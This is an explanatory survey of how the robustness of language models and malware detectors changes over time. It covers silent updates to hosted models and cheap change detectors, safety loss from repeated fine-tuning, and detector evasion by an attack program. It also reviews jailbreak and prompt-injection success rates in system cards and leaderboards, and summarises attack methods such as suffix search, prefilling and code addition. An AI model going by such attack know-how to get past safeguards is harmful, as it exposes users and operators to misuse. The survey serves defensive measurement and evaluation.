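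Capability can affect the results too. Huang and colleagues noticed that smaller models sometimes had a lower ASR than larger ones because they failed to follow complicated jailbreak instructions. If the newer models are more capable and ASR still falls overall, that would count in favour of their safety training.

Individual releases can also become less robust even when the general trend is improvement. The ASR in the Gemma family fell from 21.3% in the first generation to 12.3% in the fourth, although it rose sharply in between. Comparing only those two generations would support Huang and colleagues' conclusion, but a customer who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have received a model that was easier to attack. Researchers could test how far the general improvement extends by developing each of the 11 attacks afresh on each of the 12 models, with the same budget every time.

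## Declines without a new release: silent updates, fine-tuning and retraining

A model's robustness can change while its name stays the same. A provider may alter the model it hosts, a company may fine-tune its own copy, and the operator of a malware detector may retrain it every month. Nobody announces a new version in these cases, so testers have no obvious time to compare the old model with the new one.

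### Changes behind an unchanged name

Some early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, which may or may not have made it harder to jailbreak. Random variation can't explain a fall of 33 points. Kaplan notes that when the researchers put questions to the same version again, its answers changed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

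*ChatLog* (2023) measured ChatGPT's capability, but not its resistance to attack, from month to month and found that scores changed in steps. Its score on a reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Results then stayed stable until another shift between June and July. Occasional updates would be expected to produce this pattern, and weekly GPT tests by Liu and colleagues later found a similar step.

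Kaplan describes a more recent case that is more relevant to safety, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan adds that none of these studies gives the smallest change it could have detected.

Providers may retrain a served model, edit its system prompt, update it in response to new jailbreaks or replace it with a compressed copy that costs less to run. Some changes are unintended. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok model on X ran with an altered system prompt because of rogue employees or a bad update. It also describes faults in Anthropic's servers that year, which degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected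 them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A fault that affects only some requests is easy to miss. Suppose attacks normally succeed 5% of the time, but 20% of the time on faulty servers that handle 16% of requests. The overall attack success rate (ASR) would rise to only 7.4%, although some customers would be using a model on which attacks succeed four times as often as normal.

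### Detecting that a served model has changed

A full robustness test is too expensive to repeat every hour, but checking whether a model has changed at all can cost very little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this using log probabilities. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some providers report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the prompt "x", asks for one token and records these logarithms.

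The values fluctuate slightly even if the model is the same, partly because other customers' requests run on the same hardware at the same time. The method therefore repeats the prompt several times at each date. If a₁ and a₂ are a token's average log probabilities at the two dates, the measure of change is

S = the average of |a₁ − a₂| over all the tokens returned

The researchers judge whether S is unusually large by pooling the replies, randomly splitting them into two groups many times, and recalculating S for each split. If few random splits give a value as large as the original S, the model has probably changed.

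The single-letter method was tested on five small open-weight models and 290 altered copies. Some copies had been fine-tuned slightly, and others had some weights removed or random noise added. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. A test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a method that compares longer replies scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the single-letter method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies.

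The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. Six of the ten providers accounted for 147 of these endpoints and 36 likely changes, or slightly more than one change per endpoint per year.

Most providers don't report log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to be the first token of the reply.

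The arithmetic is simple with two candidate tokens. If their internal scores differ by g, then at temperature T the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

With a tie, p is 50%. At a temperature of 0.01, a change to the model that moves g from 0 to 0.05 raises p to 99.3%, and a few dozen replies would make this obvious. On an ordinary prompt with a g of 2, the model would pick the same token practically every time both before and after the change.

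The information in one reply about a small change in g is p(1 − p)/T². For a tied prompt this equals 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature T approaches zero. For any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², so the information approaches zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version for many tokens and almost any small change in the weights.

To find border inputs, the tester sends random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. The tester records how often each answer appears and repeats the prompts later. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, and estimate that it costs a thirtieth as much as the best earlier methods that use only output.

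*You've Changed* (2025) instead uses a standard statistical test to compare samples of text generated on different dates. The method can also detect changes caused by subtle prompt injections, so an alarm doesn't always mean that the provider has changed the model. The paper suggests that application builders could collect text together to share the cost.

### From a cheap alarm to a robustness test

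None of these detectors measures robustness. The log-probability method can react to a single step of fine-tuning, and a new type of graphics processor might also set it off. A detector is most useful for deciding when to pay for a proper test:

1. Run the full robustness test and record the detector's baseline on the same day.
2. Run the detector every hour or every day.
3. If it signals a change, repeat the check to rule out a temporary fault.
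4. If the change persists, rerun the anchor set, search for new adaptive attacks and compare the results with the earlier robustness test.
5. If the decline is within the margin, give the detector a new baseline but keep the old baseline for robustness.

The last step prevents a series of small updates from wearing robustness away without ever exceeding the margin.

If a full test costs $500, weekly tests would cost $26,000 a year. Testing every quarter and whenever the detector flags a change would cost about $2,500 a year if the model changes about once a year. The detector needs a strict threshold or a CUSUM, though, because hourly checks at the 5% significance level would raise about 438 false alarms a year.

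The quarterly tests are necessary because a detector can miss changes that matter. For example, if a provider weakened a filter that screens requests for jailbreaks, the log probabilities would stay the same, because the filter would let the letter "x" through before and after the change. Attackers may also find better methods against a model that has not changed.

### Contracts and gates in *Test Before You Deploy*

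A team that depends on a hosted model also needs to decide in advance what it will do about a change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a procedure with three parts:

- Production contracts set measurable rules for the model's behaviour in one application.
- A test suite groups prompts by the kind of risk they represent and scores each group separately.
- Compatibility gates compare these scores with the contract and start a review if any group falls short.

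In one example, a company uses a model to write code for its servers. The contract might require that more than 95% of the database code pass its tests, that all structured output follow the correct format, and that no generated code violate the security rules. A high average can't compensate for a failure in one group.

The same structure would work for robustness if one group contained attacks and the contract set a margin for the rise in ASR. Testing cannot verify a contract that allows no successful attacks.

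In a small validation, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 coding prompts and ran each three to five times by hand on seven Claude models, through the ordinary web interface. They found more changes between models in tasks with structured output than in database and authentication tasks, a difference that an overall score could have hidden. None of the prompts were adversarial, so the results support scoring each risk separately but do not show whether the method can detect a loss of robustness.

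Chishti and colleagues report one result that may reflect a silent update. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure. Chance is at least as plausible, since they also saw identical prompts produce output that passed in one run and failed in another. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough.

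A gate also has limited power over a hosted model. It can block a move to a new dated snapshot if the company chooses when to switch. Once the provider has replaced the model, though, the company can only change its prompts, use a fallback or withdraw the feature until the replacement passes.

### Losses that build up through fine-tuning

A company that runs its own copy of a model avoids a provider's silent updates, but its own fine-tuning can weaken the model. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on medicine, then law, then computer code, with 5,000 examples for each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In an appendix, they added finance and science.

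Their safety score is the average of three results: the share of 200 harmful requests the model refuses, its truthfulness, and its freedom from social bias. The table shows averages over five runs.

| After training on | Safety score, plain fine-tuning | Safety score, SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
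| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

The model lost more than half of its safety score in three rounds of plain fine-tuning. Meanwhile, its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, and its average score on the medical, legal and coding tests rose from 38.2 to 62.7. A company that tracked only capability would have missed the decline in safety. The order of the subjects made little difference, since the safety score ended between 40.5 and 44.9 for all six possible orders of the first three.

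SafeAnchor tries to prevent this loss. It uses 500 examples to estimate which directions of change in the LoRA weights affect safety most. When training on a new subject calls for an update g, the method removes the part of g that lies along those directions:

new update = g − Πg

Π projects onto the safety directions. A more flexible version keeps part of Πg in layers that matter less for safety, which improved both safety and performance on the subjects.

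After each subject, SafeAnchor tests the model on a probe set of 200 harmful requests. A classifier called LlamaGuard decides whether each reply is a safe refusal. If s₀ is the original refusal rate and s the current one, repair training starts when

s < 0.95 × s₀

The repair trains the model for 200 steps on a mix of safety examples and examples from the current subject. The probe then runs again, and the repair can continue for up to 200 more steps. Repairs started after 3 of the 15 adaptations in the main experiment, and each needed only the first 200 steps.

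Comparing each new version with the original model is a good choice. Under SafeAnchor, the safety score never fell by more than 2.7 points in one round, so a company that allowed a loss of 3 points from one version to the next would have approved all five versions, even though the last scored 9.8 points below the original.

The exact trigger level is unclear, however. The appendix calculates it as 95% of 91.4, or 86.8, but 91.4 is the three-part safety score, not the refusal rate on the probe. The two can't be interchangeable, because every run should have been above 86.8 after the code stage, with or without a repair, yet the safety score averaged 85.2. It is also unclear whether the safety score and the probe use the same 200 harmful requests. If they do, the repairs may have inflated the final score.

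A probe of this size can detect only fairly large losses. If the original refusal rate is about 91%, a 5% tolerance puts the trigger near 87%. By the usual approximation, the true rate would have to fall to about 85% before one probe had an 80% chance of triggering a repair. The monitoring also contributed little to SafeAnchor's success. It raised the final safety score by 1.5 points, after restricting the updates had already raised it by more than 35.

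### Whether a refusal probe measures robustness

The SafeAnchor probe contains harmful requests but no adaptive attacks, so it measures how often the model refuses when nobody is trying hard to get around its training. Guo and colleagues partly tested whether the refusal rate predicts resistance to attack. After all three adaptations, they ran an automated search that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string to the model. The table compares four of the eight methods they tried.

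| Fine-tuning method | Safety score | Refusals under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.6 | 31.2% |
| With 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 49.3% |
| SafeGrad, an earlier protective method | 67.4 | 54.6% |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 78.4% |

The two measures rank the eight methods in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. In this setting, a model that had lost more of its ordinary safety was usually easier to attack. But SafeAnchor led SafeGrad by 17.8 points on the safety score and by 23.8 points under attack, so the safety score understated how much the choice of method mattered.

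This comparison covers the methods at only one date and leaves out the original model's refusal rate under attack, so it can't show how much robustness any of the methods lost or whether a probe would have detected the loss in time. The search also ran for only 20 steps instead of the usual 500, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a full search would probably have produced fewer refusals.

Other results show how a probe can fail. It would have missed the effect of the personality descriptions that Park and colleagues tested. It would also have shown only improvement in the larger Qwen3 model, even though that model resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessors.

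A fall in the refusal rate is a good reason to run a full test, because a model that complies with more of the plain requests leaves attackers less to overcome. A steady refusal rate is only weak evidence that robustness has held. Adding a few attacks from the anchor set to the probe would give better warning for little extra work, though a full test would still need new attacks fitted to the fine-tuned model.

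### Malware detectors that retrain every month

Malware research has much longer time series than research on language models. Detectors have to keep up with new programs, and researchers can replay several years of dated programs in order. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied seven kinds of Android malware detector this way. REPLICANT is an attack program that learns which harmless pieces of code to add to malware, and when to submit the result, so that the detector accepts it.

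Malware detectors became easier to evade as they aged, even though nobody altered them. Within 20 tries, REPLICANT evaded them with 70.0% of malware from their training year, 78.7% from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. These rates cover only malware that the detectors recognised before the attack, so the rise isn't simply because old detectors miss more new malware.

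Operators usually respond to ageing by retraining. McFadden and colleagues compared five maintenance plans for malware detectors over three years. In some, they first hardened the detectors by training them on successful evasions. They then either left the detectors unchanged or retrained them each month on 400 newly labelled programs. F1, a score from 0 to 100, is higher when a detector catches more malware and raises fewer false alarms. Both columns average the monthly results using area under time. The attacker had full access to the detector it trained against but did not adapt to later versions.

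| Maintenance plan | F1 on ordinary programs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no retraining | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| No hardening, monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening, no retraining | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening, monthly retraining on ordinary programs | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardening, monthly retraining that includes attacked programs | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Retraining the hardened detectors on ordinary programs improved their F1 by 18 points but raised the attack success rate (ASR) from almost zero to an average of 19.4% over three years. An operator who monitored only F1 would have concluded that the retraining was working. The ASR may have been well above the average by the end of that period. If it rose linearly from near zero, it would have reached about 39%. Including attacked programs in the monthly retraining prevented nearly all of the loss of robustness and kept F1 almost as high.

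A low ASR after hardening can rise again when the attacker gains new tools. In a separate experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against an attacker who had half of the available code pieces, and who then succeeded 8.7% of the time. They gave the attacker the other half in five equal portions without changing the detectors, and with the full set the attacker succeeded 91.3% of the time. The detectors had learned to resist particular additions and had little protection against others. The monthly retraining experiment used fixed attackers, so it doesn't show whether retraining could keep pace with an attacker who was gaining new tools.

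Herzog and colleagues found a similar weakness in their 30-month test of a wider range of detectors. They retrained each detector monthly on ordinary programs and attacked every monthly version in five ways. The strongest attack succeeded on average at least 95.7% of the time against every existing detector without a built-in guarantee except one, where it averaged 64.4%. Detectors this weak at the start have almost no room to get worse, so a long series of tests can't reveal a decline in them.

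When the retraining data included attacked programs, the attack success rate against one detector fell from 100% to 26%, but a detector with a different design remained completely vulnerable. The two studies share several authors and use the same collection of Android programs, so neither independently confirms the other.

Herzog and colleagues also built a detector whose malware score can't fall when someone adds code to a program. None of the five attacks ever evaded it, because they all work by adding code. The guarantee lowered the detector's F1 by about a fifth, from 48.1 for a similar design without it to 38.4. It doesn't cover attacks that remove or disguise malicious code.

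### What carries over to language models

In malware detection, routine retraining can erase a model's hardening against attacks even as its ordinary performance improves. Guo and colleagues found much the same in a small language model. A team should therefore test the model against attacks after every retraining, including retraining meant only to improve performance.

This remedy may work less well for language models. Mixing attacked programs into the retraining data almost fully preserved the malware detectors' robustness, but the language model's safety score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8 when its training data included 10% safety examples. Those examples were not adaptive attacks, so the experiments aren't directly comparable. A useful next experiment would test whether mixing in successful jailbreaks of the current model protects it better.

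Hardened language models are also likely to be weakest against methods they did not face in training. The success of CAISI's new hijacking attacks fits this pattern. But the growth of an attacker's abilities is harder to measure for language models than in the malware experiment, because there is no complete list of what an attacker might write. McFadden and colleagues had a finite collection of code pieces and could release a tenth of it at a time.

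Success is also easier to define for malware, because the detector either accepts the altered program or doesn't. The success rate still depends on how programs are labelled, however. McFadden and colleagues normally counted a program as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it, and REPLICANT's average success rate was 78.8%. When they required four, it was 94.1%, partly because the attacker could learn from cleaner examples. Language-model tests have the same labelling problem and also need a judge to decide how harmful each reply is.

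The built-in guarantee is the hardest result to transfer. A detector can safely ignore harmless code added to malware because the malware stays harmful, but words added to a request can change its meaning. For example, a question about poisons may be dangerous on its own but reasonable once the user explains that a child has swallowed something. A model that ignored the explanation would refuse people who need help.

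## The records that developers and outside evaluators publish

Most customers can't afford to run attack tests on every release, so they depend on published results. Developers report theirs mainly in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. Outside evaluators publish rankings and occasional studies.

A published record can show a decline if the evaluator used the same attacks and the same judge on the old and new models, reran the old models instead of copying their earlier scores, and stated how uncertain the results are. Few records meet all four conditions, and some of the best-known figures come from tests that have since changed.

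### Anthropic's comparable results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is unusually useful because Anthropic reran older models alongside the new one. The table covers four Claude models with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. The first test is a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections. Participants in a red-teaming competition wrote the attacks, and the benchmark's builders kept those that transferred well between models. For the other three tests, which use attackers that refine their attacks, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

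| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

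Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 in every test. The number of browser scenarios in which attacks succeeded fell from 81 to 11, a drop far too large to be chance. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate for single attempts fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. This is weaker evidence, because if Anthropic ran each attack once, those rates would mean about six successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and two on Opus 5.

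A customer who moved from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 would gain robustness on the Gray Swan benchmark and in computer use but lose a little in coding. In the browser test, Opus 5's attack success rate (ASR) per attempt was four times Sonnet 5's. With ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, that means about 48 successful attacks against Opus 5 and 12 against Sonnet 5. These fell in 11 scenarios for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5, so attacks apparently succeeded more often in the same few scenarios.

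Anthropic gives no margins of error with these figures, but its tables give a rough idea of them. Anthropic also ran the tests with probes, which are filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Probes shouldn't make a model easier to attack, yet the number of broken coding scenarios for Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11 when Anthropic turned them on. A difference of two or three scenarios between models is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust than the other.

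The coding test may also overstate the newest models' robustness. Gray Swan's automated attacker was trained on earlier models, and Anthropic used it on the latest ones. Attacks transferred from older models tend to understate the weaknesses of new ones, as the Gemma experiments showed.

Results with safeguards on are even less useful for tracking the model itself. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights the 0% attack success rate across the 129 browser scenarios, but that figure is for Opus 5 with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Under auto mode, attacks succeeded in only one scenario even against Opus 4.8 and in none against Mythos 5, although almost a third of attempts on Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded. A model could therefore become much weaker without changing this number. Customers who use auto mode still need the number,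 because it describes the product they have. Zero broken scenarios out of 129 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The series continues with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. Anthropic states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, so the Opus line has a comparable series of three releases over just under four months.

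### Where the series breaks

Anthropic has kept the same headings while changing the tests, so the series is shorter than it looks. The card for Opus 4.5 already listed a Gray Swan benchmark and adaptive attacks on each surface (each kind of environment in which the model works), but the benchmark was a different one, Agent Red Teaming (ART). Anthropic retired ART with the release of Sonnet 5 because Claude models had scored close to perfectly for several releases, so the benchmark could barely distinguish them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports an ASR on ART of 0.1% for a single attempt and still near zero for 100 attempts.

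When nearly every attack on a benchmark fails, the benchmark can't show much improvement, but it can still show a decline. According to commentary on the Opus 4.8 card, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 9.6% of cases on ART, up from 6.0% for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledged that the newer model was somewhat less robust. ART had therefore shown a regression shortly before its retirement. Running it on each new model for a few more releases would have taken few resources.

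Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both did better than Opus 4.8, but on different benchmarks, so these figures don't show whether Opus 5 is more robust than Opus 4.7. Opus 5 may have surpassed Opus 4.7, or it may only have regained robustness that was lost in Opus 4.8. Testing Opus 4.7 on the new benchmark would settle this for the attacks in that benchmark.

The browser results have a similar break. In the earlier automated test of its browser extension, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks on the unprotected Opus 4.5 succeeded. The figure for Opus 4.8 in the later card is 31.5%. This ASR is almost four times the earlier one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the later test uses different environments and attacks by professional testers.

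This mistake is most tempting with coding results. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. With 200 attempts per scenario, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, or 38 with thinking off. The difference could be due to a severe regression, a stronger attacker or a harder set of scenarios. Anthropic's comparison table does not include Opus 4.6, so readers can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

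The older browser test was well designed in one respect. Anthropic ran four models under both old and new safeguards:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. A customer who moved from Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the new ones would have seen the ASR fall from 10.7% to 1.4%. If the model change is counted first, it accounts for 3.1 points of that fall and the new safeguards account for the other 6.2. Upgrading from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made practically no difference to the ASR for this kind of attack.

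### Regressions in recent cards

Developers sometimes report declines. In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but has a few minor regressions. Sonnet 5 was more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

Opus 5.5 also got worse in some areas. It gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single harmful requests than Opus 5, mainly when the requests were about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but regressed on surveillance and influence operations. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same generation, showed nearly the opposite pattern, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It improved on surveillance and influence operations but declined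 on weapons when testers used the API without a system prompt. A regression in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the same regression in others of its generation.

Readers can see the largest recent decline only by combining two reports. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious tasks in a computer-use test. In its summary of Opus 5.5, Anthropic states only that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% in the computer-use test, more than Opus 5.5 did. If Anthropic used the same tasks throughout, the refusal rate fell by more than 11 percentage points from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The test had 112 tasks when Anthropic ran it on Opus 5, and with that many tasks a gap of 11 points is about 2.6 standard errors.

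That conclusion needs some caution, because Anthropic revises its tests between cards and warns that this can change older models' scores. The tasks are also requests that a model should refuse outright, so the fall isn't direct evidence of weaker resistance to jailbreaks, though it does mean that someone with a malicious task would need a jailbreak less often. Resistance to prompt injection held steady or improved, so a customer who followed only those results would have missed the fall.

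Resistance to prompt injection improved more clearly in the Haiku line. Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 its most resistant Haiku model so far, although it remains less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness is in graphical computer use. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5 to 0.82% for Haiku 5.5, so the improvement did not come from refusing more of everything.

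### Models from OpenAI, Google and others

Few developers have published this much detail. When the Opus 4.6 card came out in February 2026, VentureBeat treated its breakdown of success rates by surface, number of attempts and safeguards as unusual. Much of the comparable evidence on other developers' models comes from competitors or outside evaluators.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes results for two generations of OpenAI models on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.8% of cases against GPT-5.5 and in 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of its successor, which shows no clear change. They succeeded more often against the other two versions of GPT-5.6, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A customer who replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 might therefore have kept about the same protection or roughly doubled the attacker's chances, depending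 on the version.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons between two GPT models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested the others through their public services, which may include filters. That should favour the competitors, yet the best of them, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%, against 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic is also judging its own product, on a benchmark it helped build with other developers and government institutes. It warns that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable, because that model was included in the competition that supplied the attacks. Some of the attacks were presumably written to break Gemini.

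### Measuring effort in hours and dollars

Two outside evaluators publish measures of effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. The experts still broke every system they tested.

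The improvement is probably real, because a factor of 42 is large and the testers' extra experience should have shortened the time. Such comparisons also need to use requests on the same subject. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours to find, but those for other harmful content took only 10 minutes. Someone who compared a biology result for one model with a general result for the next could mistake this difference for a thirtyfold drop in robustness. The summary of the talk gives no range for the times, and each may come from a single successful search.

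Davies also compared jailbreak resistance with capability scores and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097), with capability explaining about a tenth of the variation between models. He attributes the gains in safety to engineering effort. A developer that stopped making that effort could lose the gains even as its models became more capable. His team had recently worked with OpenAI on GPT-5, so the figures describe models that have since been replaced.

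For FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known techniques. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5, where 63 of 1,000 combinations worked, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 18 of 1,000 did. An experienced attacker would need far fewer tries. When FAR.AI's expert chose the combinations, 385 of 500 worked on Grok and 231 of 500 on Gemini.

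The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding one above an estimated $14,000, which is a statistical lower bound. A thousand failed attempts show that universal jailbreaks of this kind are either rare or absent, but they don't show which. An attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least that much, and might never succeed.

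A lower bound can hide a decline. If the true cost were $1 million for one version and $20,000 for the next, both would probably appear on the leaderboard as "above $14,000". Trying more combinations would raise the bound but make the test more expensive. The dollar cost presumably also depends on the provider's price per query, so a price cut could make a model look less robust. The share of combinations that worked doesn't depend on that price, and FAR.AI publishes it with confidence intervals.

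The bound also doesn't cover adaptive attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and an alleged narrower one that led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 days after its launch. Both models had withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations.

FAR.AI's most useful results for tracking compare successive versions of a model. It tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, using the same techniques and the highest reasoning level for both. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, although that version did better in biology. The tests found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they detected no change for those companies.

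Random search also seems to be a reasonable substitute for an expert when a model is vulnerable. Expert attacks succeeded more often, but the order of the ten combinations of two vulnerable models and five domains by success rate was nearly the same for both methods (rank correlation 0.93). A developer could therefore run random search on every internal build to see where safeguards are weakening, and reserve expert testing for releases.

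### Public rankings

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another possible series on 1 December. The company, which ranks AI models, combined five evaluations into a Safety Index that covered 56 models at launch. Four already existed. The new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse, and leaves out questions of judgment such as political bias.

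The score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives refusals more weight. This stops a model from getting the top score by refusing everything, but it also lets an improvement in one share offset a decline in the other. Suppose refusals count twice as much as answers. If a new version refuses 84% of harmful requests instead of 90%, and answers 95% of harmless ones instead of 80%, its score rises from 86.7 to 87.7. Many customers might prefer the new version, but its refusals have become less reliable. The refusal rate and the adversarial evaluation are better measures to follow than the combined score.

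Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models on its own machines without safety filters. A closed model's score can therefore change when the provider adjusts a filter. The company plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions, which would make new scores incomparable with old ones unless it reruns old models or keeps using the first version. It has preserved the launch results in a separate article, so later readers will at least have the first scores.

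A constantly updated ranking may not show how robustness changes over time, because its scores can come from different sets of probes. 0DIN, a security site, ranks models by the share of probes that succeed, but it sends different numbers of probes to different models. It lists 309 successes in 1,683 probes for Gemini 3.5 Flash (18%) and 187 in 1,385 for Claude 4.5 Haiku (14%). If the larger set contains the smaller one, Gemini received 298 extra probes. If all of those failed, the success rate against Gemini on the shared probes would be 22%. If they all succeeded, the rate would be under 1%, making Gemini the more robust model. The same problem arises when a site adds probes between scans of two versions of a model.

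Rates from different rankings are even harder to combine. 0DIN gives GPT-5.4 an ASR of 36%, the highest on its list, while Cisco measured 2.74% with single prompts and 24.68% in conversations. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* reports two further scores, one for common prompt injections and jailbreaks and one for multi-step attacks on agents. Someone tracking a model is better off following one of these sources over time than switching to whichever has the newest figure.

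### How the records compare

The table judges six records by the four conditions for revealing a decline. "Unclear" means that the published description doesn't settle the matter.

| Record | Same attacks | Same judge | Older models rerun | Uncertainty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | Yes, since the switch from ART | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, browser test | Within one card | Yes, an automatic check | Yes | No, only counts |
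| UK institute's expert time, from Davies | No, experts adapt to each model | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| FAR.AI leaderboard, from Timm and colleagues | Same techniques | Yes | Yes, within about two weeks | Yes |
| Artificial Analysis | Yes at launch, changes planned | Unclear | Only one date so far | Unclear |
| 0DIN | No | Unclear | Unclear | No, only counts |

FAR.AI's leaderboard does best, though its judge needs another check. The 600 replies that people labelled to test the judge came from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, not Grok 4.5. If the judge makes different mistakes on Grok 4.5, part of the apparent change from Grok 4.3 could be an error. The leaderboard's greatest weakness is its reliance on static attacks alone, and the UK institute's measure is strongest in covering that gap. Good results on both would be better evidence for a developer than good results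 on either alone.

Anthropic's cards could meet the remaining conditions with little extra work. Anthropic already reruns several older models and publishes the number of broken scenarios. Running one unchanged model twice would show how much the results vary between runs. Rerunning the last few models whenever a benchmark changes would connect the old series to the new one.

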